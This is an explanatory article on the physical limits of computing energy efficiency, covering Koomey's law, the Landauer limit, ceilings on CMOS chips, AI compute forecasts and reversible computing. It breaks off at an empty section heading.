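# Physical limits to computation as ceilings on Moore's law

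## Moore's law and the minimum energy of erasing a bit

The laws of physics limit how little energy a computation can use and how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Computer hardware has improved exponentially since the 1940s, and forecasters use these limits to estimate when the improvement must stop. The nearest limit applies to conventional chips, which discard information at almost every step and release heat as a result. Computers that discard no information could in principle get past it. A much more distant limit comes from quantum mechanics, and the physicist Seth Lloyd illustrated it with an imaginary one-kilogram laptop that uses all of its mass-energy to compute.

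People often say that these ceilings will end "Moore's law". That is loose, because Moore's law in the strict sense is about something else.

### What Moore's law counts

Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year. He extrapolated this trend from about 50 components to 65,000 by 1975.

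Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth in components per chip into its causes. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer devices and layouts that wasted less of the surface. He thought such improvements could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade, and this became the commonly cited version of Moore's law.

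Thermodynamics does not directly cap the transistor count, since a designer can raise it just by using more silicon. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip presented in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). But it consists of two joined pieces of silicon, each about as large as a factory can make, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

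Physics bounds the number of operations per joule of energy and the number of operations per second for a given mass. It limits operations per dollar only indirectly, because energy costs money. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates its maximum operations per dollar by multiplying a bound on operations per joule by the number of joules a dollar buys. Unlike the physical bound, this maximum rises when electricity gets cheaper.

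### Koomey's law and its slowdown

In 2011, Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, and three coauthors found that computations per joule had doubled about every 18 months since ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1946. This trend, known as Koomey's law, is the one that runs into the energy ceiling. ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts and did a few hundred calculations a second, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), so each calculation used several hundred joules.

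*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that energy efficiency doubled every 1.5 years up to 2000 and every 2.7 years since. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey revisited his own data and got 2.6 years for the later period. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Until around 2000, engineers kept the power per unit of chip area constant by lowering the voltage of transistors as they shrank them.

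Supercomputers show a similar trend. Prieto, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the record rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which works out to a doubling about every 2.6 years.

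The energy efficiency of AI chips appears to be improving faster. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the doubling time at two years, and the group's 2026 overview, *AI energy use*, keeps the figure of roughly 40% a year. The newest fit, from September 2026, is in *To Store or To Regenerate?* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues, who divided the rated power of data-center chips by their peak speed. They found that the energy per FP16 operation (arithmetic on 16-bit numbers) falls by 31% a year, which doubles efficiency every 1.9 years. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the energy per operation falls by 42% a year, which doubles efficiency every 1.3 years.

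The 1.3-year figure should not go into a long extrapolation. It comes partly from making the operation itself smaller, and designers cannot keep halving the number of bits. Even the 1.9-year figure leans on one early jump. In the same data, a trillion FP16 operations cost 14.14 joules on Nvidia's P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. The last step is a factor of 2.9 in four years, or a doubling every 2.6 years, which is Koomey's post-2000 rate again. (Two chips are a thin basis for a trend, of course.)

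*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic, claiming that the curve is already flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation. But Ho and colleagues, whose paper is one of the two works it cites for that floor, estimate a far lower limit. So if progress is flattening, the physical ceiling is probably not the reason.

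A forecaster also can't use the doubling time of a related trend to measure how fast chips are approaching an energy limit. Epoch AI estimates two such doubling times: 1.7 years for the performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023, and 2.3 years for 16-bit operations per second on a single chip.

### Turning a ceiling into a date

Call the factor by which hardware can still improve before it reaches a ceiling its headroom. Then

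years left = log2(headroom) × doubling time.

The number of doublings left before the ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of the headroom. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, which take 27 years at 2.7 years each. If the calculated ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only about nine years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

| Headroom | Doublings | Years at 1.5 per doubling | Years at 1.9 | Years at 2.7 |
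|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 30 | 38 | 54 |

The doubling time matters much more, because the time left before the limit is directly proportional to it. According to MIT Technology Review, Richard Feynman calculated in 1985 that computers could become 100 billion times more efficient, and by 2011 their efficiency had improved by a factor of about 40,000. That left a factor of 2.5 million, or 21 doublings. Computers would reach Feynman's limit in 2043 if each doubling took 18 months, and in 2068 if each took 2.7 years.

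The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant until the ceiling is reached. The last few doublings will probably be the hardest, so unless the pace picks up, the calculated date is closer to an earliest date than to a prediction.

### Landauer's argument

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a reason why ordinary computing must release heat however well engineers build the machine. *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* starts from the fact that computers rely on logical functions without a single-valued inverse, meaning that the output does not determine the input. Erasing a bit is the simplest example.

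Landauer pictures a bit as a particle in one of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well means ZERO and the right well means ONE. The operation RESTORE TO ONE must leave the particle on the right wherever it began. If the operator knows that the particle is already on the right, no action is needed. If the operator knows that it is on the left, a push takes it over the barrier and a braking force recovers the energy on the way down, so this case also uses no net energy.

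A computer must use the same procedure for both starting positions, rather than choosing between these two procedures. The underlying laws of motion are one-to-one, so two different starting states always lead to two different final states. Since the particle ends in the same place in both cases, the difference between the starting states must survive in the motions of the surrounding atoms.

Entropy puts a number on this. It is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of the number of equally likely states a system could be in. Before the reset the bit has two such states and afterwards it has one, so its entropy falls:

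ΔS(bit) = k ln 1 − k ln 2 = −k ln 2.

The bit and its surroundings together cannot lose states, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, in the amount Q = T ΔS. Hence

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

With k = 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin and T = 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules and the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. At this limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Some authors, including Ho and colleagues, give the limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, but that is kT without the factor ln 2. The error shifts estimates of when Moore's law will reach the limit by only about half a doubling period.

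Cooling the chip lowers T and therefore the minimum heat per erasure, but a refrigerator must then pump that heat into the warmer room. Even a perfect refrigerator uses enough work to bring the total energy per erasure back to kT ln 2, where T is now the temperature of the room. The total is lower only if the environment is naturally cold.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) measures each logic gate's minimum energy use by the logarithm of the ratio between its possible inputs and its possible outputs. An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it discards log2(4/2) = 1 bit. A NOT gate has two of each, so it discards nothing. The same is true of swapping two numbers, or adding one number to another while keeping the first. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at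 IBM, proved that a computer can do any computation using only such steps. A NOT gate in today's chips still uses energy, because its transistors dump their charge and turn the energy into heat. That heat comes from the circuit's design, and Landauer's argument does not require it.

### Experiments, and the price of speed

No one could measure so little heat until half a century later. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern built a close equivalent of Landauer's two wells. They held a glass bead two micrometers across in water with a laser beam that jumped rapidly between two points, which gave the bead two places to rest. To erase the bit, they weakened the laser to lower the barrier from more than 8 kT to about 2 kT, pushed the bead toward one side, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path. The average fell as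 they stretched the cycle to tens of seconds, and it leveled off near kT ln 2. Because the bead jiggles, a single run can fall below the limit by chance, so the limit applies to the average.

Experiments on other hardware have given consistent results. In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer confirmed the prediction with higher precision, using a particle in a trap run by electronic feedback. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues flipped a tiny magnetic bit using about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the minimum. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, an August 2025 review by Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, covers tests with optical devices, trapped ions, nuclear magnetic resonance and superconducting circuits. According to the review, practical erasure releases far more heat than the minimum.

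Speed is one reason, because the derivation above assumes that the bit stays in equilibrium with its surroundings throughout. An operator who works too quickly for the bead to spread over both wells and settle at every stage drags it through the water, and the work done against friction becomes extra heat. Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that this extra work falls in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time the erasure takes, so an infinitely slow process would reach the bound. A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds rather than tens of seconds.

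Fast erasure can still use little energy in absolute terms. The extra energy it needs depends on how quickly the device settles, and a bead in water settles slowly. In 2018, Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin and reached the Landauer limit at high speed, because single spins respond so fast.

### Norton's objection

Not everyone accepts the proof. In *Hot Mess*, the philosopher of physics John Norton treats the link between logic and heat as a speculation of Landauer's that later writers came to treat as a law. He objects to the first line of the standard derivation, which assigns the particle an extra k ln 2 of entropy because nobody has looked to see which well it is in. Norton argues that this confuses ignorance with thermal disorder, since the particle stays in one well and has the same thermodynamic entropy in either. Norton and John Earman also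 found circular reasoning in the literature, where some authors derive the principle from the second law of thermodynamics and then use it to defend that law against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules to get work out without putting any in.

Defenders of Landauer's principle reply that the operator's ignorance is irrelevant. One fixed procedure has to handle both starting states, and one-to-one dynamics cannot merge the two without spreading out the states of something else. In response to the charge of circularity, Bennett conceded in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but held that it still explains where Maxwell's demon fails. Bennett (1982) had attributed the failure to erasing the demon's records, since the demon can in principle measure reversibly.

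This circularity matters little for a ceiling on chips, because no hardware forecast depends on breaking the second law. Norton's other argument matters more. He holds that thermal fluctuations disrupt any process at molecular scale, and that suppressing them takes more than kT ln 2 of energy whether or not the step erases anything. If he is right, the minimum energy is higher than Landauer's limit, and reversible steps have a minimum too.

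### How many bits does an operation erase?

The limit gives erasures per joule, but forecasters want operations per joule. Converting between them requires assuming how many bits an operation discards, and this assumption can affect the result more than anything else. Demaine and colleagues considered an Intel Xeon server that did 1.2 × 10^12 computations per second on 620 watts. If each of its 4.3 billion transistors discards a bit in every computation, the server uses about 40 times the minimum energy. If a 64-bit computation discards just 64 bits, the server uses nearly 3 billion times the minimum.

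They write that if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, the gap closes in less than 18 years on the first count and within 59 on the second, but their own inputs give about 8 and 49 years. At the slower rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, the two counts give about 14 and 85 years. Narrowing that range requires a model of what transistors and wires in a real chip have to do.

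## How much room conventional chips have left, and how forecasts use the figure

The energy an arithmetic operation needs depends on how many transistors switch and how much wire the chip has to charge. Ho and colleagues estimated the smallest plausible values of both for ordinary CMOS chips, which turn their switching energy into heat. They chose 4-bit arithmetic because they wanted an upper bound on efficiency and shorter numbers cost less energy. Their formula is

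energy per operation = (Q_S × N_T) + (C_L × L × N × V²).

The first product is the energy of switching transistors, and the second is the energy of charging the wires between them.

### Switching transistors

Q_S is the heat from one switch. It has to be well above the Landauer limit because a transistor holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can carry the bit over a low barrier. The chance of this at each attempt is usually estimated as e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. A barrier at the Landauer limit gives a chance of one half. Ho and colleagues therefore add one to two orders of magnitude for reliability and use a range of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules. The bottom of that range is optimistic, since it gives an error chance of about 1 in 1,400 per attempt.

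N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at a time, so the lowest value is 30. The highest is 3,000, which allows for ten times as many transistors as the multiplier needs, all of them switching. The tenfold allowance is based on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It has 80 billion transistors, or 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

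### Charging wires

A chip signals by charging a wire and then discharging it. Each step dissipates ½CV² of energy, so a full cycle dissipates CV², where V is the supply voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. In the formula, C is the capacitance per meter (C_L) times the average wire length (L), and N is the number of wires charged per operation. Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switching transistor, so N has the same range as N_T.

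Capacitance per meter of wire stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. The authors assume it could fall tenfold, as an optimistic bound. They infer from the H100's power draw that each transistor has about 240 nanometers of wire, five times the spacing between transistor gates. If that ratio holds, this length will shrink to 190 nanometers at the roadmap's projected gate spacing for 2037, and to 12.5 nanometers at the smallest transistor size they consider possible.

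Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current is then only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. The paper uses a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

| Quantity | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
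| Heat per switch, Q_S (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 10^-18 |
| Switches or wires per operation, N_T and N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per meter, C_L (farads) | 2 × 10^-11 | 6.3 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length, L (nanometers) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| **Switching energy per operation (joules)** | 9 × 10^-19 | 5 × 10^-17 | 3 × 10^-15 |
| **Wire energy per operation (joules)** | 7.5 × 10^-20 | 5.5 × 10^-17 | 4.1 × 10^-14 |

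The middle column lists geometric means because the ranges are so wide. The two terms are almost equal, at about 5 × 10^-17 joules each, so one joule is enough for about 9 × 10^15 operations.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from the full ranges, which gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. This mean is lower than the middle case because the larger of the two terms dominates each sum, and at least one term is more likely to be large when the two vary independently. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

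Their published range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule, doesn't follow from their inputs, which give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Multiplying by V instead of V² gives both published figures, so that is presumably the mistake. It can't have affected the simulation, because with V in place of V² the middle case would be only 3.6 × 10^15, and the simulated mean would have to be lower still.

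### What the estimate leaves out

Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. With an older transistor design, a chip of 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts to leakage, close to the H100's total power of 700 watts. In the 2010s, manufacturers moved to FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it. With FinFETs, the same calculation gives about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage is negligible compared with switching, even at the ceiling, and leave it out.

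That is reasonable at moderate voltages but less so near 0.1 volts, where the most optimistic results come from. One cited study found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that the extra leakage outweighed the savings.

A bigger omission is memory. The wire lengths describe the arithmetic unit, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory. By the authors' figures, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules (5 × 10^-12 joules), over 30 times as much energy as a whole FP16 operation. Designers reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times. Still, a complete computer will probably fall short of the calculated ceiling.

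### The distance from today's chips

The H100 does about 10^15 FP16 operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 per joule. To compare this with a 4-bit ceiling, Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a simple multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This puts the ceiling at 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 for this factor, roughly one standard deviation either side.

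A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years each, they take 21 years, from 2023 to 2044. The range of 50 to 1,000 gives end dates from 2038 to 2050.

Nvidia's specifications for its Rubin chip provide a check on the factor of 16. They list 35 × 10^15 operations per second at FP4, 17.5 × 10^15 at FP8 and 4 × 10^15 at FP16. (The widely reported 50 petaflops is a "sparse" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.) FP4 is therefore 8.75 times as fast as FP16 and only twice as fast as FP8, where the square rule implies four times. Speeds are imperfect evidence about energy, since Nvidia chooses how much silicon each format gets. But the energy needed to move a number grows with its bits, not with their square, so one would expect a ratio below 16 in a real chip. Using 8.75 instead of 16 would raise the H100's headroom to about 380 and make the date a little over two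 years later.

Comparing FP4 with FP4 avoids the conversion. Rubin's power rating is 2.3 kilowatts, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Ceiling | Headroom | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 | 21 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 170 | 20 |
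| Rubin, FP4 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 310 | 22 |

At FP16, Rubin is only slightly more efficient than the H100 and less efficient than Nvidia's own B200 of 2024, which reached about 2.3 × 10^12. The progress has been in low-precision arithmetic. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Nvidia's William Dally credited the past decade's gains to shortening numbers from 32 bits to 4, rather than to smaller transistors. He said that approach was largely exhausted and expected the next gains to come from skipping calculations with zeros.

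Dally also said that the next generation of technology would reach 100 trillion operations per second per watt, or 10^14 operations per joule, which would leave room for only a 47-fold improvement. That figure goes back to a 4-bit accelerator described in 2022 and is a best case for a specialized design, but it suggests that much of Rubin's remaining headroom is overhead that engineers already know how to cut.

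### The industry's own roadmap

Chipmakers' roadmaps are less optimistic, projecting that the energy efficiency of logic gates will only about double over the next dozen years, according to Frank and Edwards (2025) in *Industry perspective*. At one doubling every 2.7 years, it would double more than four times in that time. Frank and Edwards attribute the slower pace to thermodynamics. A transistor needs a minimum difference in potential energy between "on" and "off" to switch reliably, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that minimum.

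Michael Frank works for Vaire Computing, which is developing chips that recover their switching energy, and the article argues that such chips will inevitably take over. He therefore has a commercial reason to stress how little room conventional chips have left to improve. But he made a similar case in slides for Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research center. He estimated there that conventional CMOS was only about ten times away from its ultimate low-level limits.

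The roadmap figure also agrees with Ho and colleagues' inputs. At the pessimistic ends of their ranges, which come from the roadmap for 2037, wires shorten from 240 to 190 nanometers and the voltage falls from 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together, these changes cut the energy of charging a wire by a factor of 1.7.

The middle case of Ho and colleagues leaves a factor of 200 partly because they count energy per operation, which also falls when a designer uses fewer gates, whereas Frank counts energy per gate. The rest of the difference comes from optimistic assumptions about devices. Their middle case assumes a supply of 0.24 volts and a third of today's capacitance per meter. If capacitance instead stays where it has been since 2007, and voltage stops at 0.5, the practical minimum according to one of their sources, the middle case falls by a factor of seven. That reduces the H100's headroom to about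 30 and the time left to 13 years. Since neither quantity has moved much, the lower half of the range from 50 to 1,000 looks more likely than the upper half.

### Forethought's higher ceiling

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined how far AI could improve chips if it took over their design. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it labels a rough research note, Forethought accepts that about two orders of magnitude of improvement are possible within the current paradigm, then considers what a better irreversible technology could do.

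An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it discards 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten erasures to allow for intermediate steps. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude. That is nearly 22 doublings of efficiency, which would take 58 years at 2.7 years per doubling.

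By the square rule, Ho and colleagues' ceiling for 8-bit arithmetic is about 1.2 × 10^15, which is lower than Forethought's by a factor of more than 20,000. Two assumptions explain most of the gap. Forethought assumes each operation erases ten bits, while Ho and colleagues' middle case, scaled to 8 bits, has about 1,200 transistors switching. Forethought also assumes each erasure uses only the Landauer limit of energy, while Ho and colleagues assume about 60 times that for reliability. Wires and the spread of the simulation account for the remaining factor of four.

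Ten erasures is very few for an irreversible circuit. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and by Demaine and colleagues' measure it discards about 115 bits. Reducing that to ten requires keeping the intermediate results and undoing them without erasing anything, which is already reversible computing. A ceiling for fully irreversible logic is therefore closer to 3 × 10^18, even with perfect devices.

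### The AI winter argument

Some people have taken nearness to the Landauer limit as a sign that AI progress will stall. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a transistor in that year's chips used 1,175 times the Landauer limit per switch. The post predicts that chips will use up the remaining three orders of magnitude in about 20 years, or in 10 if wires and other losses reduce the possible gains. Developers could then no longer improve AI by running known algorithms on ever more computing power, and progress would slow into an "AI winter" unless better algorithms arrived fast enough.

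One commenter checked the figure against a games console that does 10^13 operations per second on 200 watts. At the Landauer limit, 200 watts would allow nearly 10^23 erasures per second, which is ten orders of magnitude more. If physics accounts for three of those orders and general inefficiency for one, each operation must involve a million erasures to explain the rest, which the commenter thought excessive.

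It isn't absurd for real hardware, since the H100 has 148,000 transistors per FP16 operation. But the commenter had found the weak point, because a limit on energy per switch only loosely constrains energy per operation as long as designers can reduce the number of switches. The post also errs in the other direction, by overstating the room left per switch. Switches have to be reliable, so if Ho and colleagues' middle value is right, that room is closer to a factor of 20 than 1,000.

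Another problem is that energy was a minor cost. By the post's own figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $5 million, of which energy made up $350,000.

### From joules to dollars

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. At 2.9 × 10^14 FP16 operations per joule, that is at most about 10^22 operations per dollar, however cheap the chips become.

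The ceiling on operations per dollar is about 2,000 times higher than what an H100 offered in 2023. According to Ho and colleagues, the chip cost about $30,000 that year, and running it for five years cost about $3,000 in electricity. At full speed for all five years, it would do 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or about 5 × 10^18 per dollar. To reach the ceiling, energy efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 200, and the other factor of 11 would have to come from hardware so cheap that electricity was the only real cost.

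The best-known AI forecast to include a cap on operations per dollar is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called "Bio Anchors". It estimated when someone could afford the computing needed to train a transformative AI system. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100 after growing by six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the previous 60 years. That puts the cap at about 10^24 operations per dollar, a hundred times the FP16 ceiling above. Reaching it would require much cheaper electricity, lower precision or something better than CMOS. Cotra conceded that the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

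The cap turned out not to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with later data and finds that she was close on the price of computing but far off on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. This is the main reason her central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late.

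### More chips and better software

If chips reached a limit on operations per joule, total computing power could still grow for as long as companies could find more electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Energy efficiency improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth comes from buying and powering more chips.

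Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025 and that their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI chips five orders of magnitude more energy, and capturing the Sun's whole output would add nine more. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at their efficiency ceiling, running for a year on all the energy the world used in 2021, would do about 10^35 FP16 operations, ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

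Chip efficiency is even further from setting a ceiling on AI capability, because software keeps changing what an operation can achieve. Forethought guesses that better software could provide another 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. This very uncertain figure rests mostly on comparing AI training with how much computing a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. The evidence from recent progress is firmer. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

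But software progress depends partly on hardware. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If chips stopped getting more efficient, experiments would stop getting cheaper to power, and software progress might slow too.

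## Reversible computing as a way past the Landauer limit

The ceilings on conventional chips apply to hardware that erases bits and turns the energy of every charged wire into heat. A reversible computer would avoid both by using logic that preserves information and circuits that recover the energy they put into each wire. A designer can solve either of these engineering problems without solving the other.

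### Logic that keeps its inputs

The Toffoli gate, which the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli described around 1980, computes AND without discarding a bit. It takes three bits and returns three:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b)).

The Toffoli gate leaves a and b unchanged and flips c if both are 1. If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b. Applying the gate again restores c, so the gate is its own inverse, and its eight inputs lead to eight different outputs. When a and b are both 1, the gate acts as a NOT gate on c, so Toffoli gates can do anything that AND and NOT gates can.

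Every reversible gate uses up a blank bit and leaves an intermediate result behind, so a long calculation fills the memory. Erasing the memory would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer concluded from this that reversible computing was a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

Bennett found the way out in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer onto blank bits, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears everything except the inputs and the copy. Here is the procedure for a AND b AND c, with two scratch bits and one answer bit:

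| Step | Scratch 1 | Scratch 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute a AND b | a AND b | 0 | 0 |
| Combine with c | a AND b | a AND b AND c | 0 |
| Copy the answer | a AND b | a AND b AND c | a AND b AND c |
| Undo the second gate | a AND b | 0 | a AND b AND c |
| Undo the first gate | 0 | 0 | a AND b AND c |

After the last step, the scratch bits are 0 whatever the inputs were, and they got there through one-to-one steps, so the next calculation can reuse them without erasure. This answers the common objection that the computer must still erase its stored bits in the end, so that the method only postpones the heat.

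Running the whole computation backward roughly doubles the time. It also takes extra memory, because the computer has to hold its intermediate results until the backward run. Condon, Doty and colleagues note in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) that this extra memory can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Bennett's 1989 method uses less memory but takes more time. For a calculation with eight segments, the simple method runs eight segments forward and seven back, 15 in all, and holds up to eight intermediate states at once. The 1989 method clears old states and recomputes them when it needs them again, so it never holds more than four, but it runs 27 segments. Each doubling of the calculation's length adds one more state and triples the number of segments run. Quanta reverses this tradeoff, describing it as less time for more memory. No one has found a general method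 that keeps both time and memory within a constant factor of the original calculation's.

### The erasures that remain

A reversible computer still has to erase its inputs and answers when it needs space for new ones. In principle it could clear an input by computing it from the answer, but for some functions, such as those used in cryptography, that would take impossibly long. The computer also has to erase errors, because it can't run a random bit flip backward.

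Inputs and answers are usually small compared with the work in between. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, a typical job for an AI chip, takes a billion multiplications. With 8-bit numbers, the two matrices and their product hold 24 million bits. A reversible computer that erased only those bits would erase about one for every 40 multiplications, while an ordinary 8-bit multiplier discards about 115 bits per multiplication.

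### Getting the energy back

Reversible logic alone saves almost no energy on a conventional chip, where nearly all the heat comes from the ½CV² of energy lost each time a wire charges or discharges. This energy is lost because the charge flows across a large voltage difference, and the loss is the same whatever the transistor's resistance R.

Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage stays close behind it. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the standard derivation. If the rise takes a time T much longer than RC, the current is a steady CV/T, and the heat is

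I²RT = (CV/T)² × RT = (RC/T) × CV².

Raising the supply voltage gradually over a time T loses only a fraction 2RC/T of the energy lost in conventional charging, where R is the circuit's resistance and C its capacitance. A rise lasting 20 times RC therefore cuts the heat by 90%. The voltage then falls just as gradually, and the charge returns to the supply. Engineers usually do this with a resonant circuit, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and the chip's own capacitance, and outside power only makes up the losses.

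Halving the clock speed doubles T, which halves the energy per operation. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips together do as many operations per second as one chip at full speed, using half the power. (The factor of four applies to power, although Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, described it to FirstPrinciples as a reduction in "energy".) AI is a natural application because developers already split its calculations across many chips.

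Slowing a reversible circuit down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak for longer in each cycle and some losses don't depend on speed. In Łukowski and colleagues' circuits, for example, the transistors that return charge to the supply switch off below a threshold voltage, so the last of the charge is never recovered. In simulations of a 16-nanometer process, their gates used at best about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones.

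A NOT gate of this type also needs six transistors, where an ordinary one needs two. Each gate produces both a result and its opposite, so one of the two outputs charges and discharges in every cycle. In an ordinary chip, typically only about a tenth of the transistors switch at a time. An adiabatic design therefore has to recover a good deal of energy just to match an ordinary chip's energy use.

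### Why the logic has to be reversible too

A circuit can recover some energy without reversible logic. But to take charge back from a wire with little loss, the supply has to start at the wire's voltage, so another signal must still show whether the wire is high or low. Once the circuit has discarded that information, it can only dump the charge. In principle, a slow enough erasure would release only kT ln 2, but in a practical adiabatic circuit the loss is on the scale of CV². *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, therefore treats logical reversibility as the condition for savings to continue as the clock slows.

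A chip needs both energy recovery and logical reversibility to get below the Landauer limit. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues combined the two in a simulated multiplier that runs Bennett's procedure, described in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (2013).

### Ice River

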